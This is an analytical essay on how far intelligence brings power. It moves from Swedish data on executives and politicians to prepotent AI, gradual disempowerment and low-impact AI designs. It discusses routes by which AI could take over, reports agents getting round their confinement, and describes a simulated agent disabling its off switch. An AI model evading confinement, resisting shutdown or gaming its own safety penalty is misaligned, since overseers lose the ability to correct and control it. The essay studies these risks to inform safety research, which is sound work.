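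Grace argues that people who expect an AI slightly more intelligent than a person to invent better weapons by itself are comparing it with one human, when they should compare it with a hundred thousand. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about that many people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. In Grace's view, someone twice as intelligent as everybody else wouldn't get technology twice as good, but could only buy more of the technology that everybody shares.

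Grace allows an exception for work that depends on the few most capable people. If nobody alive can solve a mathematical problem, humanity can't solve it, and an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician has overtaken all of society on that problem. How far a superintelligence could get without society's help therefore depends on how many routes to power are like mathematics rather than the Manhattan Project.

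The argument from culture is convincing about Alice, but it is weaker when applied to AI. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to accumulate culture, and have accumulated very little. Human brains are about three times as heavy as theirs, and humans have language and teach their young, so culture seems to be how human intelligence became power rather than a separate source of it.

The other weakness is that an AI, unlike Alice, starts out trained on a large part of what people have written down. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at learning from it. But they may miss knowledge that people pick up by working together, or that a factory's owner acquires with the machines. They may also lack a person's rights. How much Bob can do depends on whether he has a job, a bank account and a vote, and people could deny an AI all of these.

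Chapman thinks we mostly don't know what part intelligence plays in science and technology. Fluidity's *What Is The Role Of Intelligence In Science?* (2024), a recording of a related chapter, suggests studying what the most intelligent people do and how they do it. A good deal of this kind of evidence already exists for power.

### Intelligence, pay and office among humans

Intelligence helps people earn money, but not overwhelmingly. AI Impacts roughly estimates that someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people, earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* describes a study that followed 59,387 Swedish men for 11 years. Men with higher intelligence scores generally earned more, but the link disappeared among those with very high or very low earnings. However, *SRG 4* cites research which found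 that even among students in the top 1% for mathematical ability, differences in ability predicted how their careers turned out.

Money is only one kind of power, and Sweden has unusually good data on people who run companies, because its army used to test nearly every young man. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) combined the army's records for 1.3 million men with company records from 2004 to 2010, by which time about 26,000 of the men had served as chief executives. The written test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed each conscript and graded his "noncognitive" ability, giving higher marks for persistence, emotional stability, an outgoing character and willingness to take responsibility.

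The table describes the median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion). The last column gives each trait's weight in predicting which men became chief executives of any company.

| Trait at about age 18 | Share of men whom the median large-company chief executive exceeded | Weight in predicting who became a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Noncognitive ability | 92% | 58% |
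| Cognitive ability | 83% | 31% |
| Height | 74% | 12% |

About one man in six had a higher cognitive score than the typical head of a large Swedish company. This supports Patel's general point but not the remark about height, which mattered much less than intelligence. In the selection of chief executives, an extra centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

Even the three traits together explain little of the executives' success. The heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as ordinary workers, and still 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues allowed for the traits. On the logarithmic scale they used, the traits accounted for only a tenth of the difference. About 18,000 men with a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive went into management, but very few of them reached the top of a large company. Science Norway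 reports that the researchers think many of the most intelligent people may not want the job, but that can't be the whole explanation, since these men had chosen management. Presumably luck, contacts and skills that the army didn't measure decided most of their careers.

Politicians also score above average on cognitive tests. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses records of more than 200,000 candidates for Swedish local and national office between 1982 and 2010, with army test scores for the men born from 1951 to 1980. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test and members of parliament about 0.84, or roughly 10 and 13 IQ points. Family background doesn't explain this, because elected politicians also scored well above their own brothers.

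Of the groups that Dal Bó and colleagues compared, doctors had the highest cognitive scores, followed by academic economists and political scientists. These academics had some of the lowest leadership scores and, like Patel's physicists, are not running the world. Among politicians, too, scores don't rise consistently with power. Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, but the members score higher.

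The army's scores cover only men, and the army gave its top mark to about one man in 25, so neither study provides much evidence about genius. Both studies also concern a stable democracy in which even the most powerful people have fairly limited power. Within those limits, they suggest that intelligence is an advantage at every step up, but that a great many people will never get as far as others who are less intelligent.

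Intelligence may matter more for whole countries than for individuals. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones's claim that national IQ correlates strongly with national success, although an individual's IQ correlates only modestly with income. Jones attributes this to spillovers from intelligence. Societies with higher scores, he argues, cooperate more, save more and can organise projects as complicated as a space shuttle. If Jones is right, Patel's argument is less reassuring, because a large population of AI systems might get the benefits that a lone genius doesn't.

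But the national figures are poor evidence. The best-known collection, by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, relied on small or unrepresentative samples for many countries and used the average of neighbouring countries' scores where there were no tests. International school tests are much better made, but they don't show whether higher scores make countries richer or wealth raises scores, since rich countries can afford better schools, food and medicine. Adams and colleagues had to allow for an upward trend in Swedish scores over only a few decades. National averages would also show a stronger correlation than individual data even without spillovers, because individual luck averages out across millions of people.

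Stephen Cave, of the University of Cambridge, traces how people have used the concept of intelligence to justify colonial rule, racism and the subordination of women. In those cases the rulers already had power and cited their supposed intelligence to defend it, so they could have partly created any correlation between intelligence and power.

### From human differences to superintelligence

A weak correlation between intelligence and power among people is compatible with intelligence having an enormous effect outside the human range. A correlation describes only the group in which it is measured, and if everyone in that group has much the same intelligence, other things must explain why some have more power. Walking speed probably had little to do with which merchants grew rich in the eighteenth century, but that could not have shown how much railways would matter.

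Suppose power rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each extra standard deviation of intelligence. Intelligence would then explain only 9% of the variation in power (0.3 squared), and many powerful people would be unremarkable thinkers. If this linear relationship held at higher levels, a mind ten standard deviations above average in intelligence, higher than any human has ever been, would be three standard deviations above average in power. About one person in 740 has at least that much power, so such a mind would be far from ruling the world.

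However, nobody has a good reason to trust that line beyond the human range. Its shape is inconsistent even in the Swedish results. Among chief executives, pay rises almost in a straight line with the three traits, but in the workforce as a whole, the link between pay and cognitive ability fades at the top. Intelligence beyond the human range might bring almost nothing extra, or it might open up possibilities that no human has had.

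AI Impacts anticipates this reply and argues that human differences in ability aren't so small. In chess, the gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 Elo rating points, while the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random may be from 400 to 2,800. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. If people differ this much in ability and the most able still don't take over, that is some evidence that intelligence isn't decisive.

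It is some evidence, but mostly about systems near the top of the human range. Chess ratings also reflect years of practice, so they exaggerate how much people differ in general ability. And a human genius faces restrictions unrelated to intelligence, such as having one body and limited working hours. Several of Patel's critics think the comparison with AI fails because of these restrictions.

### Copies, trust and automated firms

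If power belongs to groups, an AI could become a group by running many copies of itself. A reader who replied to Patel imagined thousands of nearly identical copies that combined a great physicist's grasp of technology with Trump's feel for people. These abilities usually belong to different people, who have to find one another and agree on what they want. Copies could share what they learned and might start with the same goals, which would make much of the work that human institutions do unnecessary.

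This reply is strong, and no longer purely hypothetical, since OpenAI's agents worked together when they hacked Hugging Face. But copying an AI only adds to its numbers. The copies still need computers, electricity and access to the outside world, all of which other people control at first.

Critics also reply that social skill is cognitive. The Swedish psychologists called persistence and emotional stability "noncognitive" because the written test didn't measure them, but these traits are products of the brain, and nothing obvious prevents a machine from behaving the same way. Bostrom includes social manipulation in his list of cognitive superpowers for this reason. *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters most of the time when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent. However, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted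 that AI wouldn't be better than trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests, which is much harder than winning a debate.

Trust is harder to get by being clever. People trust a bank or a court partly because of its history, and because they know what will happen if it cheats them. An AI that could talk to every voter individually would have a huge advantage over a human candidate, but voters might learn that it was very good at saying whatever worked. Grace thinks that people will hesitate to rely on AI systems as long as nobody can check what they value, even if the systems perform well. This hesitation would protect people better as a system became more famous for its persuasiveness.

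A superintelligence might not need to be trusted if it could join or buy institutions that people already trust. *AI is not normal technology* answers Patel's remark about physicists by pointing out that the most powerful people hire the physicists. Powerful people can't do much to raise their own intelligence, so they pay for the intelligence of others. An AI could do the reverse and hire people with the authority it lacked. It might pay a director to sign contracts, or advise a minister so well that the minister stopped consulting anyone else.

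Grace points out that AI systems will probably not receive wages, and that the profits from their work will go to their owners. A system could therefore make its owner extremely rich without gaining any power itself. To gain power through money, it would need to steal, earn money secretly, or have an owner who let it decide how to spend the profits. Owners have an obvious motive to let it decide if it spends money better than they do.

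Corporations are the best existing comparison for superintelligence. Grace observes that much of the argument for AI catastrophe would apply to them, since they pursue goals, outperform any individual and don't share all of humanity's values. Yet hardly anyone expects them to end the human race, which supports the view that institutions can contain something more capable than a person. But a corporation is made of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or resign, and who need a habitable planet like everyone else. Patel's automated firms would have far fewer people, or none.

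Patel therefore disagrees with Bostrom much more about how AI would gain power than about whether it would. Thousands of automated firms could win customers and contracts through ordinary competition until they ran most of the economy, without any single system having to outwit humanity. Their human owners might keep all the legal authority. In an interview published by Robert Wilbin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud expects that this could go well for the average person for a long time, as goods and services became cheaper and better. But he finds it frightening to be "this sort of useless head of state" of a machine economy that nobody understands.

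## Things with vast effects and little or no intelligence

The machine economy that worries Duvenaud could leave people powerless even if no system in it was much more intelligent than they were. Sotos goes further and argues that the danger in any catastrophe lies in the means of causing it, such as a weapon or a germ, which may be directed by great intelligence, ordinary intelligence or none. If Sotos is right, people who worry mainly about superintelligence should worry mainly about those means instead.

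### The part that decides and the parts that act

Sotos divides a possible cause of harm into a central system and its peripheral systems. The central system is the part that may have some intelligence, such as a brain or a computer. The peripheral systems are whatever it uses to change the world, including words, money, laboratories and weapons. Readers can think of them as an agent and its tools, but Sotos prefers "systems" because the word emphasises the flow of information between them. A new superintelligence would start with only the peripheral systems that already existed.

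Separating a central system from its peripheral systems makes it possible to change one and keep the other constant. An asteroid the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs is deadly even though its central system has no intelligence. The same is true of smallpox, which Sotos blames for the fall of the Aztec civilisation, and of the Black Death, which caused Europe's population to collapse. The people and computers that control today's nuclear weapons aren't superintelligent either, and human words have helped to start every war in history. But if a central system loses its peripheral systems, the danger can disappear, as in Sotos's example of Stalin in Switzerland.

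Sotos also classifies threats by the kind of mind needed to produce them. Meteors and supervolcanoes needed none. Nuclear weapons, engineered plagues and human-caused climate change needed people aided by machines, and Sotos assumes that people with better software could also build killer robots. Only some future inventions might require a superintelligence. Sotos therefore concludes that securing the existing means of harm should come first.

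The asteroid supports this argument better than Stalin does. Stalin needed the security apparatus, but the apparatus also needed someone to give the orders. It existed in 1936 and 1939, but executed far fewer people in those years than in 1937 and 1938, when Stalin wanted mass killings. If a harm requires both a decision and the means to carry it out, it makes little sense to attribute the danger to the means alone.

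The apparatus was made up of informers, interrogators and clerks who understood their orders and worked out the details, though Sotos treats it as a peripheral system. One person of ordinary intelligence could do so much harm partly because thousands of other ordinary people did much of the thinking.

Sotos adds that snakes, with their tiny brains, bite 5 million people a year and kill 100,000 of them. This shows that intelligence doesn't make people safe from less intelligent animals. But the deaths come from millions of separate encounters and have never threatened a civilisation, so snakes aren't a superpower even in the sense that an asteroid is.

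### How much damage an asteroid can do

The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hit what is now the Yucatán Peninsula in Mexico about 66 million years ago. It was 10 to 15 kilometres across and left a crater about 200 kilometres wide, according to *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* (Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues, 2025). About 75% of all species died out, and vegetation disappeared from nearly the whole world.

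Most of those species lived far from the crater. The impact threw up dust, soot and sulphur that blocked sunlight, which cooled the planet and disrupted photosynthesis for years or decades. Rodiouchkina and colleagues measured the sulphur that settled in rocks around the world and estimated that the impact released about 67 billion tonnes. This is about a fifth of the estimate from earlier computer models, so the winter that followed may have been milder than scientists thought.

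The damage also depended on where the asteroid landed. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, a 2017 paper, attributes much of the cooling to soot from rocks at the impact site and argues that an impact was unlikely to cause a mass extinction unless it struck rocks of the right kind. If so, the asteroid's enormous effect was partly due to chance.

Impacts of this size are rare. Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021), in *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, simulated nearly 130,000 asteroids over a billion years and counted how many hit the Earth. They expect two to four impacts by asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide in that time, or one every 250 to 500 million years. For asteroids more than 5 kilometres wide, they expect 16 to 32. The chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide will hit in any particular century is therefore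 between one in 5 million and one in 2.5 million, not counting comets, which the simulation left out.

A disaster of this kind is therefore very unlikely in the near future. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger similarly argue that if humanity dies out in the next century, human activity will almost certainly be the reason, because humanity has survived the last hundred centuries in much the same natural environment. If they are right, the mindless hazards that matter most are the ones people create.

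### AI that nobody could stop

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, introduce the term "prepotent AI" for a technology that could be dangerous whether or not it was superintelligent. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would have both of these results:

- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has done so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
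- No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group agreed that they should.

People might still influence how a prepotent system transformed the Earth, as a town can dig channels for a flood it can't hold back, but that wouldn't count as stopping the transformation. The definition therefore requires a vast impact that people can't stop, but leaves open who, if anyone, can steer it. The definition also covers a system that becomes prepotent after people have started using it.

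Critch and Krueger suggest three capabilities that might make an AI system prepotent. One is technological autonomy, the ability to do new research and engineering better than the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined. Such a system might build other prepotent systems, or expand its own activities until people could resist them no better than wild animals can resist human industry.

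Another is social acumen, the ability to manipulate countries into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust as evidence that words can have effects on this scale, attributing it in large part to one person's highly influential language at a time of unrest.

The remaining capability is replication speed. An AI system might copy itself and use up the Earth's resources too quickly for people to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare this to a virus that takes a large animal's cells apart to copy itself and kills the animal as a side effect. The virus doesn't have to be more intelligent than its host in any ordinary sense, because it only has to get past the immune system, which is a much narrower problem.

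Only the virus is an example of power without intelligence. Technological autonomy is in one respect a higher standard than superintelligence, because Bostrom compares a superintelligence with individual human minds, while Critch and Krueger compare a technologically autonomous system with all the leading experts together. Such a system might lack social skills and so not meet Bostrom's definition, but it would still be intelligent. The Holocaust and Stalin's terror each required a state full of people willing to carry them out.

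The comparison with a virus is also incomplete. A virus can be extremely simple because its host's cells already contain the machinery to make more viruses. Computer worms similarly spread through machines that people have already built, and some have crossed the internet in minutes without any intelligence. But software would need mines, power stations and chip factories to consume the Earth's physical resources. It would have to know how to build them, which takes a great deal of intelligence, or people would have to keep building them for it.

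Critch and Krueger accept that a superintelligence could probably exist and could plausibly threaten humanity, but they prefer not to start from it because an AI system could be extremely dangerous without having all the skills in Bostrom's definition. They also think Bostrom's reasons for expecting a superintelligence to be unstoppable, such as instrumental convergence, depend on its behaving roughly like a rational agent. They instead look for "minimum viable existential risks", the smallest sets of capabilities that could threaten human survival. This approach is sensible because a safety test that flagged only superintelligence might miss a system that was brilliant at engineering and poor at everything else.

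Critch and Krueger argue that a prepotent system, one that changes the Earth and that nobody can stop, would probably kill everyone even if it had no hostile intentions. People need particular amounts of oxygen, a narrow range of temperatures, liquid water and complicated food, while machines can already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. If the system kept changing the Earth, it would probably eventually destroy one of the conditions people need to survive. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would most likely be unlivable.

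This argument has the same weakness as the theorem about random goals, which is that nobody would set out to build an arbitrary system. Critch and Krueger partly accept this, since they say the chance of survival depends on how much effort people put into safety beforehand. But the argument still shows that a system could be deadly without wanting anything from people, or anything at all.

### Losing influence to many ordinary systems

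Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of automated decision-makers, including ones that compete with one another. A catastrophe could therefore result from many systems interacting, even if none of them was prepotent alone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger and Duvenaud, later developed a detailed version of this idea in *Position* (2025). They call it "gradual disempowerment" and contrast it with the sudden takeovers that AI safety researchers usually discuss.

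The argument begins with the claim that large social systems serve people as well as they do because people influence them. People do this deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because the systems need them. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers can't neglect them completely, and a company has to offer its workers enough to make them turn up.

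If AI became a cheaper or better alternative to people in one job after another, including management, art and even companionship, each employer or government department would have its own reason to use it. Nobody would have to intend the overall result. As people became less necessary, they would lose the influence that came from being needed. In the economy, they would lose their wages and their part in making decisions. In culture, machines would produce more and more of what people read and watch. The state might become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with little room for democratic participation. Changes in one area could also make it harder to resist changes in another, until the loss was effectively irreversible.

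None of this requires an AI to seek power, so Thorstad's criticisms of instrumental convergence don't apply. The individual systems needn't be superintelligent either, although Kulveit and colleagues expect them to become more capable than human experts in many fields.

People would probably compete with other people using AI before they competed with AI alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can disempower their users, argues that this competition could be enough to start the process. A team of people and AI assistants might produce work that didn't reflect its human members' values, but still win business by working faster or better. An increasing amount of important work would then express values that its supposed authors didn't hold.

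*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models the core of the argument mathematically. In the model, an adviser pursues some objective other than preserving the power of the person it advises, and its advice affects how much influence it will have later. This is a more worrying version of a system that only answers questions, because a person might choose every question and remain free to reject every answer, yet gradually come to depend on the adviser. The model shows how a person could lose control this way, but it can't show how common that would be.

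Critics have raised several objections to the idea of gradual disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum reply, grants that people may stop earning wages but points out that some would still earn a large income from capital. This is a good reason to doubt that humanity as a whole would become poor. However, the reply concedes that only a small fraction of people would own this capital. Income also doesn't guarantee control, since Duvenaud's useless head of state could be extremely rich.

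Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) raises a more basic objection: "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Nobody chose the overall course of the Industrial Revolution, and people have always lived with markets and customs that no one designed. Even so, people who never had complete control can still lose much of their influence. Workers have won better conditions by going on strike, and governments have fallen when soldiers refused to shoot, but neither method would work if nobody needed the workers or soldiers.

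In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument leaves out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, such as economic losses leading to political ones, but not feedback that would slow it down. Historically, people have organised against changes that threatened them. They also act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A society that expected AI to make people irrelevant might restrict it, fight over it or split into places that used it and places that didn't.

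This seems the most serious of the objections, because people would start to notice the process while they still had a good deal of influence. They might not use that influence well, though. Someone who slowly stops disagreeing with an AI adviser may have no obvious complaint, unlike a worker who loses a job to AI. Jedlička doesn't find the prospect of resistance especially comforting either, and thinks a "social singularity", a sudden break in the life of a society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, could be among the most serious disruptions. If so, the belief that superintelligence is coming could have vast effects even if superintelligence doesn't exist.

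### Hazards that adapt and hazards that do not

An asteroid can do as much damage as almost anything, but it can't choose a target, respond to defences or try again if it misses. Astronomers can calculate its orbit years in advance, and it won't change course in response, so their predictions stay valid apart from small corrections.

Astronomers have found most of the largest near-Earth asteroids. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025) counts 873 that are more than a kilometre wide and estimates that about 50 remain undiscovered. The search for smaller ones is much less complete, with 11,343 found that are wider than 140 metres and about 14,000 still to find. The European Space Agency (ESA) is particularly concerned about asteroids between 100 and 300 metres wide, which could devastate a region. ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* estimates that astronomers know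 of only about 30% of them.

Engineers have also moved an asteroid. In September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, which is about 170 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid called Didymos. *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* reports that the collision shortened Dimorphos's roughly 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes, plus or minus one. The spacecraft's momentum alone would have shortened it by only about seven minutes. Debris flying off the surface gave the asteroid an extra push, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. Photographs in ESA's *Hera’s asteroid shows its crater face* (2026) show that the impact turned one whole side of Dimorphos into a flattened crater.

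NASA reported in March 2026 that DART had also changed the time the pair takes to orbit the Sun, by 0.15 seconds in 770 days. Such a small change matters only because it adds up. The Earth takes about seven minutes to travel its own diameter, so an asteroid heading for its centre would need to arrive about three and a half minutes early or late to miss. At 0.15 seconds per orbit, a shift that large would take roughly 3,000 years to build up.

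An asteroid the size of Dimorphos would be much easier to deflect if it were travelling alone. Didymos is nearly five times as wide and therefore about a hundred times as heavy, so without it DART's push would have had about a hundred times the effect, and a few decades' warning might be enough. But a 10-kilometre asteroid has almost 2,000 times the volume of Didymos, and one spacecraft like DART would hardly move it. Space officials have also warned that nobody has a deflection mission standing by (The Washington Times, 2026). DART shows that people can defend themselves against some asteroids if they have enough time, but it isn't evidence that they could stop another dinosaur-killer at short notice.

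Pathogens don't think, but they adapt, which makes them harder to defend against. Viruses make mistakes when they copy themselves, and the few mistakes that help a virus get past people's immunity become more common. This can happen quickly, since a generation of the virus that causes Covid-19 lasts about ten hours, according to Sotos. Attempts to make an HIV vaccine have failed for four decades.

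Adaptation without foresight has limits. A virus can't hold back its best strain until vaccines run out, or choose which laboratory to infect first. Smallpox, one of the deadliest diseases in history, changed slowly and had no animal host in which to survive. By 1980, people had eradicated it through a vaccination campaign that they planned several steps ahead and the virus could not anticipate.

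Smallpox also had no power to steer events, even in Mexico. It killed the Aztecs' enemies as well as the Aztecs, and did not determine who would rule afterwards. Hernán Cortés and his local allies had plans for the country, and they took advantage of the destruction, much of which the disease had caused.

An institution can plan because it has human minds in it. If people hid from Stalin's police, the police could question their relatives, reward informers or change the rules about who could travel. They could also prevent resistance before it was organised. Their ability to plan makes institutions much harder to defend against than a disease with the same death toll, although their opponents are just as intelligent and can plan too.

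The table compares these hazards with the two that might come from AI.

| Cause of harm | How it responds to defences | Steering power |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | It doesn't | None |
| Smallpox or plague | Strains that get past the defences spread, without any planning | None |
| Stalin with the Soviet security apparatus | People plan ways round them | A great deal |
| AI that copies itself too fast to stop | Anything from virus-like adaptation to deliberate planning | None, unless it can plan |
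| Many AI systems that gradually replace people | Owners, users and the systems themselves adjust separately | Possibly very little in any one place |

Gradual disempowerment is unusual because humanity could lose steering power without anything else gaining it. Companies and governments would still adapt to protect their own interests when people resisted, for example by moving work to a country with weaker laws, but the overall direction might be one that no person or machine had chosen.

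OpenAI's agents, which found ways around their confinement and shared what they learned, are already more like an institution than a virus. We can therefore learn little from the asteroid about how much intelligence matters when somebody is trying to prevent the harm. Sotos's argument is most persuasive for hazards that nobody is resisting or that nobody could stop.

A planner can also use a mindless hazard to steer events. Someone who engineered a plague could choose when and where to release it, even if they couldn't control how it spread. A spacecraft that can deflect one asteroid away from the Earth could in principle deflect another toward it, though NASA says that DART could not have put Didymos on a collision course with the Earth.

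## Whether a superintelligence could be built to limit its own effects

A superintelligence would be much harder to stop than an asteroid or a disease, because it could plan. But the harm it did would depend on its goals, and its designers would have some influence over those. If they could get it to avoid large effects, people might be able to use its intelligence without fearing its power.

A superintelligence could lack power because it had no way to act, because it had no goals, or because its designers had made it keep its effects small. A locked-in mind, with no way to act, would be useless as well as harmless. A mind without goals could answer questions but wouldn't care what people did with the answers. A low-impact AI would have a goal, such as curing a patient, but would count large side effects against any plan for achieving it.

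### A penalty for changing the world

A goal that sounds harmless can justify drastic action if the system pursuing it is capable enough. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that a system told to filter spam from one email account could succeed by shutting down the internet. Designers could add a rule against that, but they would need more and more rules as the system became more capable. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a general definition of a small effect, so that even a system with a carelessly chosen goal would do little damage.

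Their low-impact AI chooses the action with the highest value of U, where:

U = u − μR

Here u is how well the action achieves the task, R is how much it changes the world, and μ (mu) is how heavily that change counts against the action. Suppose the system has three options.

| Action | u | R | U if μ = 0.01 | U if μ = 1 | U if μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
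| Modest act | 5 | 1 | 4.99 | 4 | −5 |
| Takeover | 100 | 1,000 | 90 | −900 | −9,900 |

With μ at 0.01, the system takes over, and at 10 it does nothing. It chooses the modest act at any μ between about 0.1 and 5, so the designers seem to have plenty of room for error.

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if designers started with a very high μ and slowly lowered it until the system did something useful, the first thing it did might be dangerous. Suppose the modest act has an R of 60 instead of 1, perhaps because news that the AI had done anything at all would influence economic policy and the future of AI research. The system then does nothing while μ is above 0.1 and takes over as soon as μ falls below that, so no setting makes it choose the modest act.

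For this reason, among others, they want u to have an upper limit that the system can approach fairly easily. If no action can score more than 5 on the task, a takeover scores no higher than the modest act and incurs a far larger penalty, so the system never prefers it. In this example the limit improves safety more than any choice of μ. The penalty still matters, because without it a system might take over to make its success slightly more certain.

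### How to measure a change

To calculate R, the system compares the world in which people switched it on with the world in which they didn't. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the "on" signal through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, so there is always a tiny chance the signal never arrives. The system then estimates what the future would be like if the signal had failed to arrive, and tries not to make the actual future very different.

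Limiting an AI's effects is difficult because every act eventually changes almost everything. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of an extremely close election. The voter votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because of eating apricots instead of biscuits, and Bob loses. The effect is large, but nobody could have foreseen it, and many other small things could have decided the result. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want R to measure only what someone could have predicted from knowing that the AI was on.

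One version uses billions of unrelated facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how likely each combination of these facts would be with the AI on and with it off. R is the largest difference it finds:

R = the largest value of |P(w | on) − P(w | off)|

Here w is one possible combination of all the facts, and P is its probability. The facts only have to be so numerous and varied that an AI couldn't take over the world without affecting some of them, and nobody has to measure them.

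Read literally, this formula could give a result close to zero even if the AI had changed nearly everything. With billions of facts, any exact combination is extremely improbable whether the AI is on or off, so even the largest difference between the two probabilities could be tiny. Adding up the differences would fix this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the formula. But this kind of mistake is worrying, because a superintelligence with a reason to look for such gaps would probably find ones its designers had missed.

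They also consider measuring impact by how easily someone could detect it later. A person who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace probably had very little impact. R could similarly depend on how much evidence an ideal future observer would need to tell that the AI had ever been on. Nobody would have to list any facts, but no real designer could perform the calculation.

Two problems remain whichever measure the designers choose. The system calculates its own penalty, so if it rewrites the part of itself that makes predictions, it may change what the penalty means. Many low-impact systems could also have a large impact together, as in gradual disempowerment. Armstrong and Levinstein propose addressing the second problem by making each system indifferent to the others. They admit that this is a patch, and that people stop patching an idea when they can no longer think of anything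 wrong with it, which may be before it is safe.

### Important work from low-impact systems

R measures only the size of a change, so it might penalize a system as much for curing malaria as for creating a new disease. Armstrong and Levinstein try to get round this problem, using the example of people who want to deflect an asteroid from the Earth with a laser. A single low-impact AI would not help them, because saving the Earth would have an enormous impact.

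One proposal uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid. Alice is designed to give the correct horizontal coordinate and otherwise change very little, judged only by what would happen if Bob were off. It can do both, because the laser would miss without the vertical coordinate. Bob calculates the vertical coordinate on the assumption that Alice is off. In reality both are almost certainly on, so people get both coordinates and hit the asteroid.

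Alice can even be nearly sure that Bob is on, since it doesn't care about that possibility. But if the two were mobile robots, each would have to act as if the other were off even while looking at it, and Armstrong and Levinstein can't say what the robots would do. The method also needs a task that people understand well enough to divide into harmless parts, such as aiming a laser. It isn't obvious how to divide the search for a cancer treatment this way.

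Another of their methods asks the AI to make a lucky outcome more likely. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. A year later, people announce whether that stock did better than all the others. R compares only the futures in which they announce success, so the world in which the AI gave good advice has to resemble the world in which the random device picked the best stock, as it would one time in a thousand. The AI can make its owners rich, but anything else it does to the world still counts against it.

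In both examples, people keep most of the steering power. They decide that the asteroid should miss or that one stock should win, and the systems supply information the people lack.

### Keeping other goals achievable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid comparing whole worlds. Their method, attainable utility preservation, compares only what the agent could achieve. The designers give the agent its real task and a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue. Before acting, it estimates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal after the action, and how well it could do so after doing nothing. The adjusted reward is:

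task reward − λ × (total change in the auxiliary values) / (total auxiliary value after doing nothing)

The weight λ (lambda) serves the same purpose as μ. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for crossing a room, and a crate is in its way. If it does nothing, it could achieve values of 10 and 6 on its two auxiliary goals. Pushing the crate into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck, would cut the 10 to 4. That is a change of 6 out of 16, or 0.375. With λ at 0.67, the setting Turner and colleagues normally used, the penalty reduces the robot's reward by 0.25. Walking round the crate changes the values by only 0.6 in total, for a penalty of 0.025, so the robot walks round.

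The method penalizes gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. There is nothing wrong with an agent becoming better at what people want, but an agent that avoids being switched off also becomes better able to achieve nearly all its auxiliary goals, and the penalty is meant to discourage that. The auxiliary values closely resemble the definition of power in Turner's theorem about keeping options open, so the method in effect penalizes the agent for gaining or losing power.

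Turner and colleagues tested the method in simulated worlds made of a few squares. They chose the auxiliary goals at random and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects, although none of the goals was about side effects. This suggests that different goals depend on many of the same things, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few of them will preserve much else. The result is encouraging, but the simulations did not include an economy that the agent could disrupt or people it could manipulate.

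Even there, the basic version failed an important test by disabling its off switch. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, but it could still disable the switch after waiting, so the act seemed to change very little. With Turner and colleagues' usual settings, the agent counted the change as 1 when it should have been about 250. They proposed comparing longer sequences of events to correct this.

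More recent research keeps the penalty but gives it a smaller role. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gives an assistant five separate goals in order of importance: deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. ("Corrigible" means willing to accept correction.) The task reward is capped, and the goals are weighted so that success at the task can't make up for violating a more important goal. Nayebi proves that in a simple game where a person can switch the assistant off, the assistant's best policy is always to wait for the person's decision. If it learns the goals imperfectly in training, the chance that it violates one stays within a limit proportional to the errors.

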